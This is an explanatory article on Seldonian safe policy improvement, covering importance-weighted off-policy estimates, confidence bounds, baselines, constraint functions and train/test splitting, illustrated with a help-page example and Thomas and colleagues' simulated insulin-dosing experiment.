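# Seldonian safe policy improvement: choosing a candidate policy on one part of the data and testing it on the rest

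## The problem and the procedure in outline

Seldonian safe policy improvement is a statistical procedure for deciding whether to replace a decision rule already in use. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and the rewards that follow them. The procedure picks a single new rule using one part of the records of past decisions, then tests that rule on the rest. If the test supports, at a stated confidence, the claim that the new rule is no worse than the old one, the procedure returns the new rule. If not, it returns "no solution found", and the old rule normally stays in use.

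Hospitals follow dosing protocols, websites have rules for choosing advertisements, and insulin pumps have calculators that set the injection before a meal. All of them keep logs, which a learning algorithm can search for a rule that looks better. As Thomas (2015) points out in his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, somebody still has to decide whether to deploy it. Nobody has run the new rule, so its performance has to be estimated from logs that a different rule produced, and such estimates vary widely from one data set to the next. Trying the rule out is a poor idea when a bad rule costs money or hurts patients.

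This problem has occurred in simulation. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues simulated insulin dosing for a person with type 1 diabetes and ran a conventional algorithm that returned the dosing rule with the highest estimated performance. Although the algorithm's objective penalised low blood sugar, it often returned rules that made low blood sugar more common. Their Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials.

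### Policies, trajectories and returns

A *policy* π is a decision rule that takes action a in situation s with probability π(a|s). A *trajectory* τ is the sequence of situations, actions and rewards in one logged episode. In an advertising system, an episode might be one visitor's whole history with the site, and in the insulin simulation it was one day. Each trajectory counts as a single data point, however many steps it has.

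The *return* R(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory. Some applications discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^(t−1) for some γ between 0 and 1. The total is usually also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, by subtracting the lowest possible total and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals. The *performance* of a policy, ρ(π), is its expected return, which is the long-run average return if the policy were run repeatedly in the same environment. Performance is a fixed number that cannot be observed directly.

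The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the logs, often the one now in use. The *baseline* is the minimum acceptable performance for a new policy, usually the performance of the policy now in use.

In a small example, a company has two versions of a help page, A and B, and shows each visitor one of them at random, with probability 0.5 each. A visit either solves the visitor's problem (return 1) or does not (return 0). The log holds 1,000 visits, each a trajectory of one step. Version A succeeds 60% of the time and version B 40%, but the analyst does not know this. The policy in use therefore has a performance of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The candidate to replace it is "always A", whose true performance is 0.6.

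### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Averaging the logged returns would tell the analyst about the coin-tossing policy, and the question is about "always A". Importance sampling, a technique much older than the Seldonian work, closes the gap by reweighting. If the old policy produces some trajectory more often than the new one would, the log contains too many copies of it and each copy should count for less. If the old policy produces it too rarely, each copy should count for more. The correction is the ratio of the two probabilities, and multiplying it by the return gives the *importance-weighted return*:

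R(τ) × ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

The product runs over all the steps of the trajectory and contains only the policies' action probabilities. The chance of a trajectory also depends on how the environment responds, but the environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it. Those factors therefore appear in both the numerator and the denominator, and they cancel. The analyst needs to know only how likely each policy was to take each logged action, and doesn't need a model of patients or visitors.

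The average of these weighted returns is correct in expectation. Summing over every trajectory that the old policy can produce,

Σ Pr(τ|old) × [Pr(τ|new) / Pr(τ|old)] × R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ|new) × R(τ) = ρ(new)

For the help pages the calculation is short. The table uses the counts one would expect in a log of 1,000 visits.

| Action | Probability in the log | Probability under "always A" | Importance weight | Visits | Successes | Sum of weighted returns |
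|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 500 | 300 | 600 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 200 | 0 |

The sum of 600 over 1,000 visits gives 0.6, the true performance of a policy that the company has never used.

Reweighting requires that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the company had never shown version A, its data could not be used to estimate how A performs. Thomas proves that when this condition fails and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is on average too low, never too high. That is the safer error for anyone who wants to avoid overrating a new policy.

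Long trajectories are harder to evaluate because the weight is a product with one factor per step, so it can grow exponentially. If each trajectory had 20 choices between A and B instead of one, "always A" would give a weight of 2²⁰, about a million, to the rare trajectory in which the coin came up A every time, and zero to all the others. The average would still be correct in expectation, but in a log of 1,000 trajectories it would almost certainly be zero.

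### A lower confidence bound

The estimate from a real log of 1,000 visits might be 0.57 or 0.63 rather than exactly 0.6, and a candidate worse than the current policy can look better by luck. The procedure therefore subtracts a margin for chance from the estimate and compares the result, a *lower confidence bound*, with the baseline. A lower confidence bound is a number computed from data that exceeds the true value with probability at most δ.

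The simplest way to get one is the inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Take n independent numbers X₁, …, Xₙ, each between 0 and b, all with the same mean μ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ (average of the Xᵢ) − b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here the Xᵢ are the importance-weighted returns and μ is the performance of the new policy. The margin is proportional to the range b and inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving the margin takes four times as much data. Increasing the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 widens the margin by only about a quarter.

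Suppose the analyst had chosen "always A" before looking at the data. The weighted returns are either 0 or 2, so b = 2. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2 × √(2.996 / 2,000), or about 0.077. If the average is 0.6, the lower bound is 0.523. That is above the current performance of 0.5, so the company has statistical grounds for switching.

A 95% confidence lower bound comes from a method that, over many data sets, gives a bound that is too high at most 5% of the time. Thomas describes a researcher who reports to an executive that 0.8 is such a bound on a new policy's performance. The researcher would be wrong to add that the performance is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because nothing random remains once the data are in, so the performance either is at least 0.8 or it isn't.

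Hoeffding's inequality works for the help pages because b is only 2. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) applied it to 100,000 trajectories from mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, with episodes of 20 steps. The importance-weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but b has to cover the largest possible value, which was over a billion. The resulting 95% lower bound was −5,831,000, which is valid but useless because the quantity being bounded cannot be less than zero. Long episodes therefore call for tighter bounds that depend less on the range.

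### The procedure and its guarantee

With these pieces in place, the whole procedure fits in five lines:

1. Split the logged trajectories into a training split and a test split, since a bound computed on the records that picked the candidate would be too high too often.
2. Choose one candidate policy, using the training split only.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, using the test split only.
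4. If the bound is at least as high as the baseline, return the candidate.
5. Otherwise return "no solution found" (NSF).

The guarantee is a single inequality:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data set. Here a denotes the whole five-line algorithm, no longer an action, and a(D) is what it returns when run on D. The *constraint function* g measures undesirable behaviour, and any value above zero is unacceptable. For policy improvement, g(π) can be the baseline minus ρ(π). In the example, g is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 for "always A", which is acceptable, and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for "always B", which is not. NSF is acceptable by definition.

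Only the data set D is random in the inequality. Thomas and colleagues explain that if we drew many complete data sets and ran the algorithm on each, we would expect at most roughly 100δ% of the results to be unacceptable.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the candidate is worse than the baseline. The algorithm returns it only if the bound reaches the baseline's performance, which would put the bound above the candidate's true performance. A valid bound does that with probability at most δ, and this holds for any candidate because the test split played no part in choosing it. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the quality of the search in line 2, although a bad search leads to more NSFs.

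The guarantee covers all runs of the procedure, including those that return NSF, so it does not mean that a returned policy is good with confidence 1 − δ. In Thomas's counterexample, an algorithm ignores the data, returning NSF 95% of the time and some policy the other 5%, and the baseline is set higher than any policy can reach. The algorithm satisfies the guarantee with δ = 0.05 because it returns an unacceptable policy only 5% of the time, yet every policy it returns is unacceptable.

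### Where the procedure and its name come from

The idea of guaranteed improvement came before any practical way to achieve it. In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford published conservative policy iteration, with a proof that its policies keep improving. But when Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tried it on a small grid-navigation problem in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, it needed more trajectories than their whole experiment covered to change the policy even once. In the same paper, they set out the five-line procedure, with a baseline and a δ that the user chooses, and tested it on problems that included advertisement targeting with data from a large company.

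Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues introduced the name "Seldonian" with a broader framework in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), and published the framework in *Science* two years later. It extends the approach from policies to other products of machine learning, such as classifiers and regression models, and lets the user choose what g measures, so that a fall in performance is just one of many kinds of undesirable behaviour. It also shifts work from the user to the algorithm's designer. Ordinarily, a user who wants to rule out some behaviour has to build a penalty or a restriction into the learning problem, and getting that right takes knowledge of the data that the user often lacks. Under the framework, the user says what counts as undesirable and how often it may happen, and the designer has to make sure that the inequality holds.

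Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Asimov's robots obey laws that forbid harm outright. The researchers who chose the name think these laws fail to control the robots adequately because they don't allow for probability, and that the problem Seldon solves would probably have needed probabilistic constraints. According to the project's website, UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an algorithm that had to be certain it would never cause harm would be "paralyzed with indecision".

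A *Seldonian* algorithm is one that satisfies the inequality. Hoeffding's bound makes this possible because it holds for any distribution on a known range. That generality also makes the bound wider than most data require, and for some problems it needs an impractical amount of data. A *quasi-Seldonian* algorithm instead uses an approximate bound, which rests on a reasonable but strictly false assumption. Student's t-test, for instance, treats the average as normally distributed. For the 1,000 help-page visits, it gives a lower bound of about 0.55, where Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.52. With an approximate bound, the chance of returning an unacceptable policy is only approximately limited to δ. The 2015 paper on policy improvement made the same distinction, using the terms "safe" and "semi-safe".

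Thomas and colleagues do not let designers avoid this distinction by narrowing an algorithm's stated scope. A designer could, for example, take an algorithm that uses the t-test, declare that it is only for data whose averages are exactly normal, and call it Seldonian. Real averages are only approximately normal, so the algorithm would not provide the guarantee implied by that label in real applications. They ask designers to call such an algorithm quasi-Seldonian and to state the false assumption openly. They also note that medical researchers routinely rely on the same approximate tests, even where the stakes are high.

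## Setting the baseline, the constraint and the permitted failure rate

The user has to fix the baseline, the constraint function g and the permitted failure rate δ before looking at the data, because the guarantee treats all three as constants. If the help-page company tests a candidate at δ = 0.05, sees it fail narrowly and tries again at δ = 0.10, its permitted failure rate was effectively 10% from the start. Lowering the baseline after a narrow failure also weakens the guarantee, by an amount that is harder to determine.

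### Three ways to set the baseline

The baseline can be a number that the user picks. The company might set it at 0.5, so that a help page has to solve at least half of its visitors' problems, or at 0.53 because switching pages costs money. The guarantee then holds exactly, but only for that number. If the coin-tossing policy really solves 55% of problems, a baseline of 0.5 lets through a worse policy that solves 52%.

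The current policy's performance is usually not known exactly, so the obvious baseline is an estimate of it. In their 2015 experiments on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues set the baseline to an estimate of the initial policy's performance and treated it as a fixed number. "No drop" therefore holds only relative to the estimate. An average over 1,000 help-page visits has a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate could easily be 0.48 when the true performance is 0.5. A policy with a performance of 0.49 would then count as acceptable.

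How much this matters depends on where the estimate comes from. Suppose both pages succeed half the time, so "always A" is exactly as good as the coin toss. Suppose also that the company uses an approximate bound based on the normal distribution. "Always A" then passes 5% of the time, as intended, when it is compared with the true value of 0.5. It passes about 8% of the time when it is compared with an estimate from a separate log of 1,000 visits, because chance now affects both numbers. It passes only about 2% of the time when the estimate comes from the same log, because chance then tends to move both numbers in the same direction.

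A direct test of the difference makes use of that link. For each record, the analyst subtracts the logged return from the weighted return, which gives wR − R, or (w − 1)R, where w is the importance weight. The average of these numbers estimates how much better the new policy is than the old one, and the analyst compares its lower bound with zero. In the original example, where A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%, the records look like this:

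| Record | Share of visits | wR | (w − 1)R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, problem solved | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| B, problem solved | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| Either page, not solved | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The mean of (w − 1)R is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is the true improvement. Its variance is 0.5 − 0.1² = 0.49, so its standard deviation is 0.70. For wR alone, the variance is 4 × 0.3 − 0.6² = 0.84 and the standard deviation is 0.92. The paired test therefore has a smaller margin for chance, even though it also accounts for the uncertainty about the baseline.

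Thomas and colleagues used a more cautious test in their diabetes simulation. They computed an upper bound on the current policy's score and a lower bound on the candidate's, and required the lower bound to be at least as high as the upper one. This test is valid but more conservative than necessary, because it allows for bad luck in both estimates at once. The table compares the methods on a log with exactly the expected counts, using normal approximations and δ = 0.05 (split equally between the bounds in the two-bound test).

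| Test | Comparison with 1,000 visits | Room to spare | Visits at which the candidate just passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or estimated baseline of 0.5 | 0.552 against 0.5 | 0.052 | about 230 |
| Two separate bounds | 0.543 against 0.531 | 0.012 | about 770 |
| Paired difference | 0.064 against 0 | 0.064 | about 130 |

Pairing reduces the variance only when the variance of the old policy's estimate is less than twice the covariance of the two estimates (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024, *Δ-OPE*). When returns are 0 or 1 and the old policy produced the log, the covariance of wR and R is ρ(new)(1 − ρ(old)) and the variance of R is ρ(old)(1 − ρ(old)). Pairing therefore helps whenever the new policy's expected return is more than half the old policy's, which is true of any candidate worth testing.

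The gain also depends on the bound. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, which in the example is 2 for both wR and (w − 1)R. The margin is 0.077 either way, so the paired test is no tighter, but it means the company no longer has to know the baseline.

Jeunen and Ustimenko's estimator also works when a company collects its log with a third, more random policy, as is common. It then weights each return by the difference between the new and current policies' action probabilities, divided by the logging policy's probability. In their simulations of recommendation systems, the paired estimators gave smaller errors and detected real differences more often. In their live tests on a short-video platform, a policy trained to maximise a lower bound on the difference raised its target metric by 0.14% to 0.32%, while one trained on the ordinary lower bound raised it by 0.04% to 0.27%. Those intervals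 overlap, so the live tests are weaker evidence for pairing than the simulations.

Pairing does little for long trajectories, because weights can reach a million and subtracting 1 from a weight that large changes almost nothing. For problems with a limited number of distinct situations, *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead estimates how a new policy shifts the frequency of each situation relative to a reference policy, then calculates the difference in performance from those shifts.

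### Constraints on things other than the return

A user may care about something that the return measures badly or mixes with other things. In the 2019 framework, the user can therefore supply a second return function, r′, that scores each trajectory only for the behaviour in question. The constraint function is

g(θ) = E[r′ | θ₀] − E[r′ | θ]

where θ₀ is the policy that produced the data and θ is the new one. If r′ is the ordinary return, g is the fall in performance, and the framework gives back plain policy improvement.

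Suppose the help-page company also logs complaints. It can set r′ to −1 for a visit that ends in a complaint and to 0 for any other visit. Then g is the complaint rate under the new policy minus the rate under the old one, and the constraint rules out an increase. The company can still search for a candidate that solves as many problems as possible. The paired estimator still works because the expected value of (1 − w)r′ is g. Since g measures harm, the test now uses an upper bound on g, and the candidate passes only if that bound is at most zero.

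To define this r′, the user only has to recognise a bad outcome in the log, without knowing which policies cause it. *Advanced Topics*, a UMass tutorial on Seldonian algorithms, describes an interface in which the user labels outcomes as undesirable or not. If the labels are badly chosen, the guarantee is still valid, but it applies to the outcomes as labelled rather than to those the user meant to avoid.

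The constraint function can also express an absolute limit. For a classifier that decides whether tumours are malignant, g could be the probability of missing a malignant tumour minus 0.001. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds g from the expected harmfulness of the responses.

A user can impose several constraints, each with its own δ. The framework requires each inequality to hold separately, which is weaker than requiring all of them to hold together. An algorithm could respect two constraints at δ = 0.05 each and still break one or the other in up to 10% of runs. If the candidate has to pass both tests, the five-line procedure returns a policy that breaks either constraint at most 5% of the time. A candidate that breaks the complaints constraint, for example, passes the complaints test at most 5% of the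 time, whatever happens in the other test. Requiring a candidate to pass every test also leads to more refusals, because a good candidate has more chances to fail.

The Seldonian Toolkit, a set of open-source Python libraries with a graphical interface, puts these choices into software. As Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, describe it, the user writes each requirement as an inequality and attaches a δ. A lender that wants to approve men and women at similar rates would write

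abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0

where PR is the positive rate, the share of applicants whom the model approves. The user can assemble such an expression from drag-and-drop blocks or start from one of five ready-made definitions of fairness. The toolkit's engine then returns either a model or NSF, and a separate library plots accuracy, solution rate and failure rate against the amount of data.

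According to Seldonian ML's *Tutorial H*, to learn a policy with the toolkit, the user supplies past episodes, the constraints and a policy parameterisation, which is a formula whose adjustable numbers determine the policy. The toolkit works only with models defined by such a formula. The project's home page, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, lists random forests and support vector machines among the models it doesn't support.

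### Why a penalty does not do the same job

An algorithm with a penalty in its objective maximises performance minus λ times the amount of harm, where λ is a weight chosen by the user. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the user wants to keep a risk below some level, but has to specify a penalty weight or a limit on how far the new policy may diverge from the old. Finding the setting that achieves the goal takes trial and error, which uses up data.

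Thomas and colleagues show how hard it is to guess λ. They used entrance exam scores to predict the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students. Ordinary linear regression overrated men relative to women by 0.28 grade points. A penalty on that gap with λ = 0.1 reduced it only to 0.26, while λ = 1 reduced it to 0.04. With their quasi-Seldonian algorithm, the user instead specifies the largest acceptable gap. They set this limit at 0.05 grade points, and the resulting gap was 0.03. An admissions officer can judge whether a gap of 0.05 grade points is tolerable, but the effect of a given λ depends on the size of the prediction errors, which the officer doesn't know beforehand.

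Even with a well-chosen λ, the harm measured on a small data set may be zero by chance when the true harm is large, and an algorithm that only subtracts a penalty will return a solution anyway. Raising λ does not fix this, because λ multiplies the measured harm, which is wrong.

Penalties are still useful for goals the user is willing to trade against each other. In the diabetes problem, Thomas and colleagues suggest trading off blood sugar control against the amount of insulin injected, while keeping low blood sugar as a constraint. A penalty can also guide the choice of candidate. When they added one with λ = 0.1 to their grade-prediction algorithm and kept the safety test, the gap was still 0.03, although the same penalty alone had almost no effect.

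### What the permitted failure rate means

The permitted failure rate δ limits how often data sets lead to a bad policy, not the share of returned policies that are bad. That share was 100% in Thomas's counterexample, and it can also be high in less contrived cases, even when the procedure works as designed.

Suppose a company repeats the procedure on 1,000 fresh data sets with δ = 0.05, and its search for candidates is poor. In 900 cases the candidate is very slightly worse than the baseline and passes the safety test 5% of the time. In the other 100 the candidate is good and passes half the time. The procedure returns 45 bad policies and 50 good ones, and returns NSF the other 905 times. Its failure rate is 4.5%, within the 5% limit, but 47% of the 95 policies it returns are bad.

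| Setting | Bad policies returned | Good policies returned | Share of returned policies that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.05, 10% of candidates good | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| δ = 0.01, 10% of candidates good | 9 | 25 | 26% |
| δ = 0.05, 50% of candidates good | 25 | 250 | 9% |

The second row assumes normally distributed estimates. Under that assumption, a good candidate that passes half the time at δ = 0.05 passes about a quarter of the time at δ = 0.01. A stricter δ lowers the share of bad policies but also rejects many good ones. In this example, finding better candidates lowers that share much further and also raises the number of good policies.

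Only a borderline candidate passes as often as 5% of the time, so the 47% figure is less serious than it looks. In the paired help-page test with 1,000 visits, a candidate two percentage points worse than the current policy would pass about 0.5% of the time. Most of the bad policies that pass a sound test are therefore only a little worse than the baseline.

However, δ does not limit how bad a failure can be. A user who cares about severity can instead choose a guarantee on the expected loss. The method of Prinster and colleagues keeps the deployed policy's average loss below a stated level, with the average also taken over the data sets that could have been drawn. Severe failures therefore count more than mild ones, but the user gives up the limit on how often a data set leads to a policy whose average loss exceeds that level.

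### Average harm and individual harm

Performance and every g of the form above are averages, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still make some people worse off. Showing everybody page A instead of page B raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, but some visitors may understand B and not A. Their share could be anywhere from zero to 40%, and we can't determine it from the log because each visitor saw only one page.

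The Seldonian framework offers partial remedies. The user can add a constraint for each group that needs protection, but the algorithm will then more often return no new policy. In the diabetes simulation, Thomas and colleagues used only one simulated patient's data at a time, so each guarantee applied to an individual patient. It is still an average over that patient's days, so some days may be worse than before.

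In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) limit the probability that a new person receives a treatment and does worse than they would have without it. If the limit is 5%, the expected number harmed among 1,000 new people is at most 50. In their example, a treatment benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, so a decision-maker who looks only at the average would treat everyone.

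For each new person, the method tests the hypothesis that the treatment would harm them. It compares their score with those of people in earlier data, and assigns the treatment only if the evidence against harm is strong enough. Nobody is observed both with and without the treatment, so Jin and Egami use observable stand-ins for harm. Their limit holds in randomised experiments for any finite amount of data, without assumptions about how outcomes arise, but only approximately in observational studies, where they have to estimate who was likely to get the treatment.

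This is narrower than Seldonian policy improvement because it covers only a single choice between treating and not treating, with an outcome that is either good or bad. Its probability is taken over both the earlier data and the new person, whereas δ is a probability over data sets alone. The limit also applies to everyone who arrives, treated or not, so if the policy treats only 10% of people, a 5% limit would allow half of those treated to be harmed.

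## Splitting the data

A permitted failure rate of 5% applies to one test of one policy. If a company searches its log for a good policy and then tests that policy on the same log, the true failure rate can be many times higher. The procedure therefore divides the log in two, choosing a policy on one part and testing it on the other. The remaining questions are how to divide the log and whether another method would waste less data.

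### Why one data set cannot both choose and test

In their 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues explain the problem with searching over just two policies. The algorithm tests both on the whole data set at level δ and returns one that passes. If both are worse than the baseline, each test wrongly passes its policy with probability up to δ. The algorithm fails if either policy passes, so its failure rate can be as high as 2δ. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

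The risk of adopting a bad policy grows quickly with the number of candidates tested. Say the help-page company writes 20 new pages, shows each to a separate group of 1,000 visitors, and compares each success rate with a fixed baseline of 0.5. Every page's true success rate is just below 0.5, so none is acceptable, but each has about a 5% chance of passing. The tests are independent, so the chance that all 20 pages fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the company adopts a page it should have rejected. That page will also look convincing, because the best of the 20 estimated success rates will average about 0.53.

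In general, let Θ be the set of policies that the search could return and |Θ| the number of policies in it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound, or Boole's inequality). The failure rate is therefore at most

min{1, δ|Θ|}

The true rate reaches δ|Θ| only if no two tests err on the same data set. When the policies are similar, their tests tend to err together, and the rate is lower. But most searches adjust continuous numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, so |Θ| is infinite and the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. A search for the highest estimate also tends to pick policies whose estimates are too high.

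### Why the split restores the guarantee

A fixed policy that is worse than the baseline passes the safety test with probability at most δ. The candidate policy c is not fixed, because it depends on random data. Splitting the data makes the bound apply to c as well, because c depends only on the training split D₁ and is tested on the test split D₂.

1. Suppose D₁ has come out in some particular way. The candidate is now one definite policy, just as if the company had named it before collecting any data. The records in D₂ are independent of those in D₁, so their distribution has not changed.
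2. If c is acceptable, no error is possible. If it is not, it passes with probability at most δ, like any other fixed policy.
3. The chance of an error is therefore at most δ however D₁ comes out, so it is also at most δ on average over all the ways D₁ could come out.

In symbols,

Pr(error) ≤ δ × Pr(c is unacceptable) ≤ δ

A better candidate search lowers the failure rate because it selects fewer unacceptable policies. If only a tenth of candidates are unacceptable, the failure rate is at most δ/10.

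Suppose the company with 20 pages picks the page with the highest average on a training split, then tests it on the rest of the data. Any luck that helped the page get picked doesn't affect its test average, which is centred on its true performance, just below 0.5. The page passes about 5% of the time, instead of 64% when the company picks and tests on the same data.

The proof holds however the analyst uses the training split. She can plot it, compare a million policies on it, or cross-validate within it, as the next section describes, without correcting δ. But the test split must not influence the choice of candidate, so testing a second candidate on the same split needs separate treatment.

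### How much data to keep for the test

A larger test split gives a tighter bound but leaves less data for finding a good candidate policy. The table shows Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05 for a log of 1,000 records. The last column doubles the margin because the weighted returns for "always A" range from 0 to 2.

| Test records | Margin, returns between 0 and 1 | Margin for "always A" |
|---|---|---|
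| 800 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.109 |
| 200 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

The true performance of "Always A" is 0.1 higher than that of the policy in use. If its test average equals its true performance, it passes with 800 test records, narrowly fails with 500 and fails by a wide margin with 200.

The cost of a small training split depends on how hard the choice is. Suppose one policy improves on the baseline by a tenth of the standard deviation of a single record's estimate, and every other policy exactly matches the baseline. Suppose also that the estimates are normally distributed and independent across policies. The company has 1,000 records and tests whichever policy looks best on the training split, at δ = 0.05. This is how often it ends up with the better policy:

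| Training / test | Choosing between 2 policies | Choosing among 20 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 74% | 31% |
| 50% / 50% | 68% | 46% |
| 80% / 20% | 40% | 33% |

With two candidate policies, choosing with 200 training records finds the right one 84% of the time, so it makes sense to use the rest of the data for the test. With 20 policies, the same number of records finds the right one only 35% of the time, and an even split works better.

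People mostly choose the split by convention. Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the data in the training split and 80% in the test split, both in their 2015 algorithm and in the regression algorithms of their 2019 paper. The tutorial code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% and 60%, and describes this as "an arbitrary choice" and the best partition as an open question. No study of policy improvement seems to have settled the question. The 2019 paper suggests starting with most records in the test split and moving them to the training split one by one until some stopping rule indicates that the candidate is good enough.

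The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.hyperparam_search.HyperparamSearch* can tailor the ratio to the problem by trying several fractions. For each one, it draws records with replacement from the candidate data, builds artificial training and test splits, runs the algorithm on them many times and estimates how often a candidate would pass. The guarantee still holds after this tuning as long as the real test uses none of the records used for tuning.

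Whatever the ratio, records are split at random, so the same log can produce a new policy under one split and a refusal under another. *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (2021) measured this instability in a related problem, choosing which variables belong in a regression. Its simulations split the same data set 50 times and compared the selections. With half the data used for selection, one selection method picked a variable with a strong true effect in about 77% of splits. Adding artificial noise to the data instead of splitting them raised that to more than 90% for most data sets. The Seldonian guarantee still holds despite this instability because it already averages over random splits, but the instability can be awkward to explain to whoever has to approve the new policy.

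### Testing every policy on all the data

If the company can list a few policies before it looks at the data, it doesn't need a split. It can test all l policies on all n records, each at level δ/l, and return whichever passing policy looks best. By the union bound, the probability that any unacceptable policy passes is at most l × δ/l = δ, so the company can safely reuse the data to pick among the policies that pass.

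Dividing δ widens the margin, but using all the records narrows it. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin is tighter than that of a split with m test records when

ln(l/δ) / n < ln(1/δ) / m

which rearranges to

l < (1/δ)^((n−m)/m)

At δ = 0.05, the limit is about 2 policies when compared with a split that reserves 80% of the data for the test, 7 when the split reserves 60%, and 20 when it reserves half.

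These limits understate the advantage of testing every policy on all the data, because a split can also fail by selecting the wrong candidate to test. In the example with one better policy, testing both policies on all 1,000 records at δ/2 finds the better one 88% of the time, compared with 74% for the best of the three splits. With 20 policies, the figures are 64% and 46%. So for a short list, testing every policy with a union bound can find a better policy more often than splitting, even when the union bound's margin is wider.

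Testing every viable policy is no use for an open-ended search. A policy with 100 adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²⁰⁰ possible versions. With 1,000 records, the union bound over all of them gives a margin of 1.05, which is wider than the range of returns. With a split, the margin does not depend on how many policies the search considers, even if there are infinitely many. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues list the choice between the two approaches as an open question. They consider testing every viable policy mainly for a user who has a few ideas for improving the current one.

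### The diabetes simulation

The 2019 diabetes simulation used the union bound instead of splitting its data. Thomas and colleagues simulated a patient with software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in early tests of diabetes treatments. Their main experiment used one of the software's ten simulated adults, adult#003, who ate three meals of random size at random times each day.

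Before each meal, a calculator set the insulin dose:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

The target was 108 milligrams per decilitre. A doctor has to tune the settings CF and CR for each patient, and too small a CR leads to too much insulin. The researchers supposed that a doctor had proposed a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15. Each day the policy in use drew a random pair of settings from those ranges. The ranges included good settings, with CR near 10, and dangerous ones that often caused low blood sugar.

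The algorithm could narrow the ranges by choosing one of 27 smaller rectangles of settings, each covering a quarter of the original area, and drawing each day's settings only from that rectangle. The settings stayed the same all day, so the importance weight was a single ratio instead of a long product. It was 4 for a day whose settings fell inside the rectangle and 0 for any other day. The researchers used a version of importance sampling that here reduces to averaging over the days inside the rectangle, about a quarter of the total. They also used predictions from a rough model of the patient to make the estimates less noisy. The model was not reliable enough to choose the settings, because the ones that looked best in it caused frequent episodes of low blood sugar.

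The return penalised squared deviations from the target, twice as heavily below it as above it. The constraint applied the same penalty to low readings only and required that this penalty not increase. The two-bound test described earlier used one upper bound for the current policy and 27 lower bounds for the alternatives, so δ = 0.05 was split evenly across 28 bounds, giving each a failure rate of about 0.0018. The algorithm selected the rectangle with the highest estimated return among those that passed. The bounds came from Student's t-test, which makes the algorithm quasi-Seldonian.

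The researchers ran 200 trials with amounts of data ranging from five days to a year, and compared the algorithm with a version that lacked the constraint. The unconstrained algorithm always proposed a change, often a harmful one when data were scarce. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes changed the policy after one month of data, and after about five months it did so in every trial. The constraint caused little delay, since the unconstrained algorithm needed roughly 75 days of data before at least 95% of its proposals were safe, and the quasi-Seldonian one started to return policies frequently at about the same point.

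Both algorithms made high blood sugar slightly more common, which the constraint did not forbid. When the researchers constrained time spent with high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned NSF in all 32 trials. This was correct because each of the 27 rectangles would have either broken the constraint or lowered the expected return. They then repeated the experiment on all ten simulated adults with four constraints, running 32 trials for each combination. The rate of unacceptable changes stayed well below 5%.

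The main experiment had no failures in 200 trials at each amount of data. This is strong evidence, because it rules out a failure rate above about 1.5% at that amount with 95% confidence. No failures in 32 trials rules out only rates above about 9%, so the results for the other patients are persuasive together but not individually. All of these experiments used a simulator and a very simple dosing rule, and Thomas and colleagues present them as a proof of principle, not as a treatment to deploy.

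A split would also have been unattractive in this experiment because it would have left very little data for choosing a candidate. A 20% training split of 75 days holds 15 days, and on average fewer than four of them would fall inside any one rectangle. A bound at 0.0018 is conservative, but it uses every day of data.

### Testing several candidates on the test split

A middle course is to use the training split to cut a large set of policies down to a few, then test those few together. Thomas and colleagues asked in 2019 whether this would work better than testing a single candidate. Later work suggests that it often does, but not when there is very little data.

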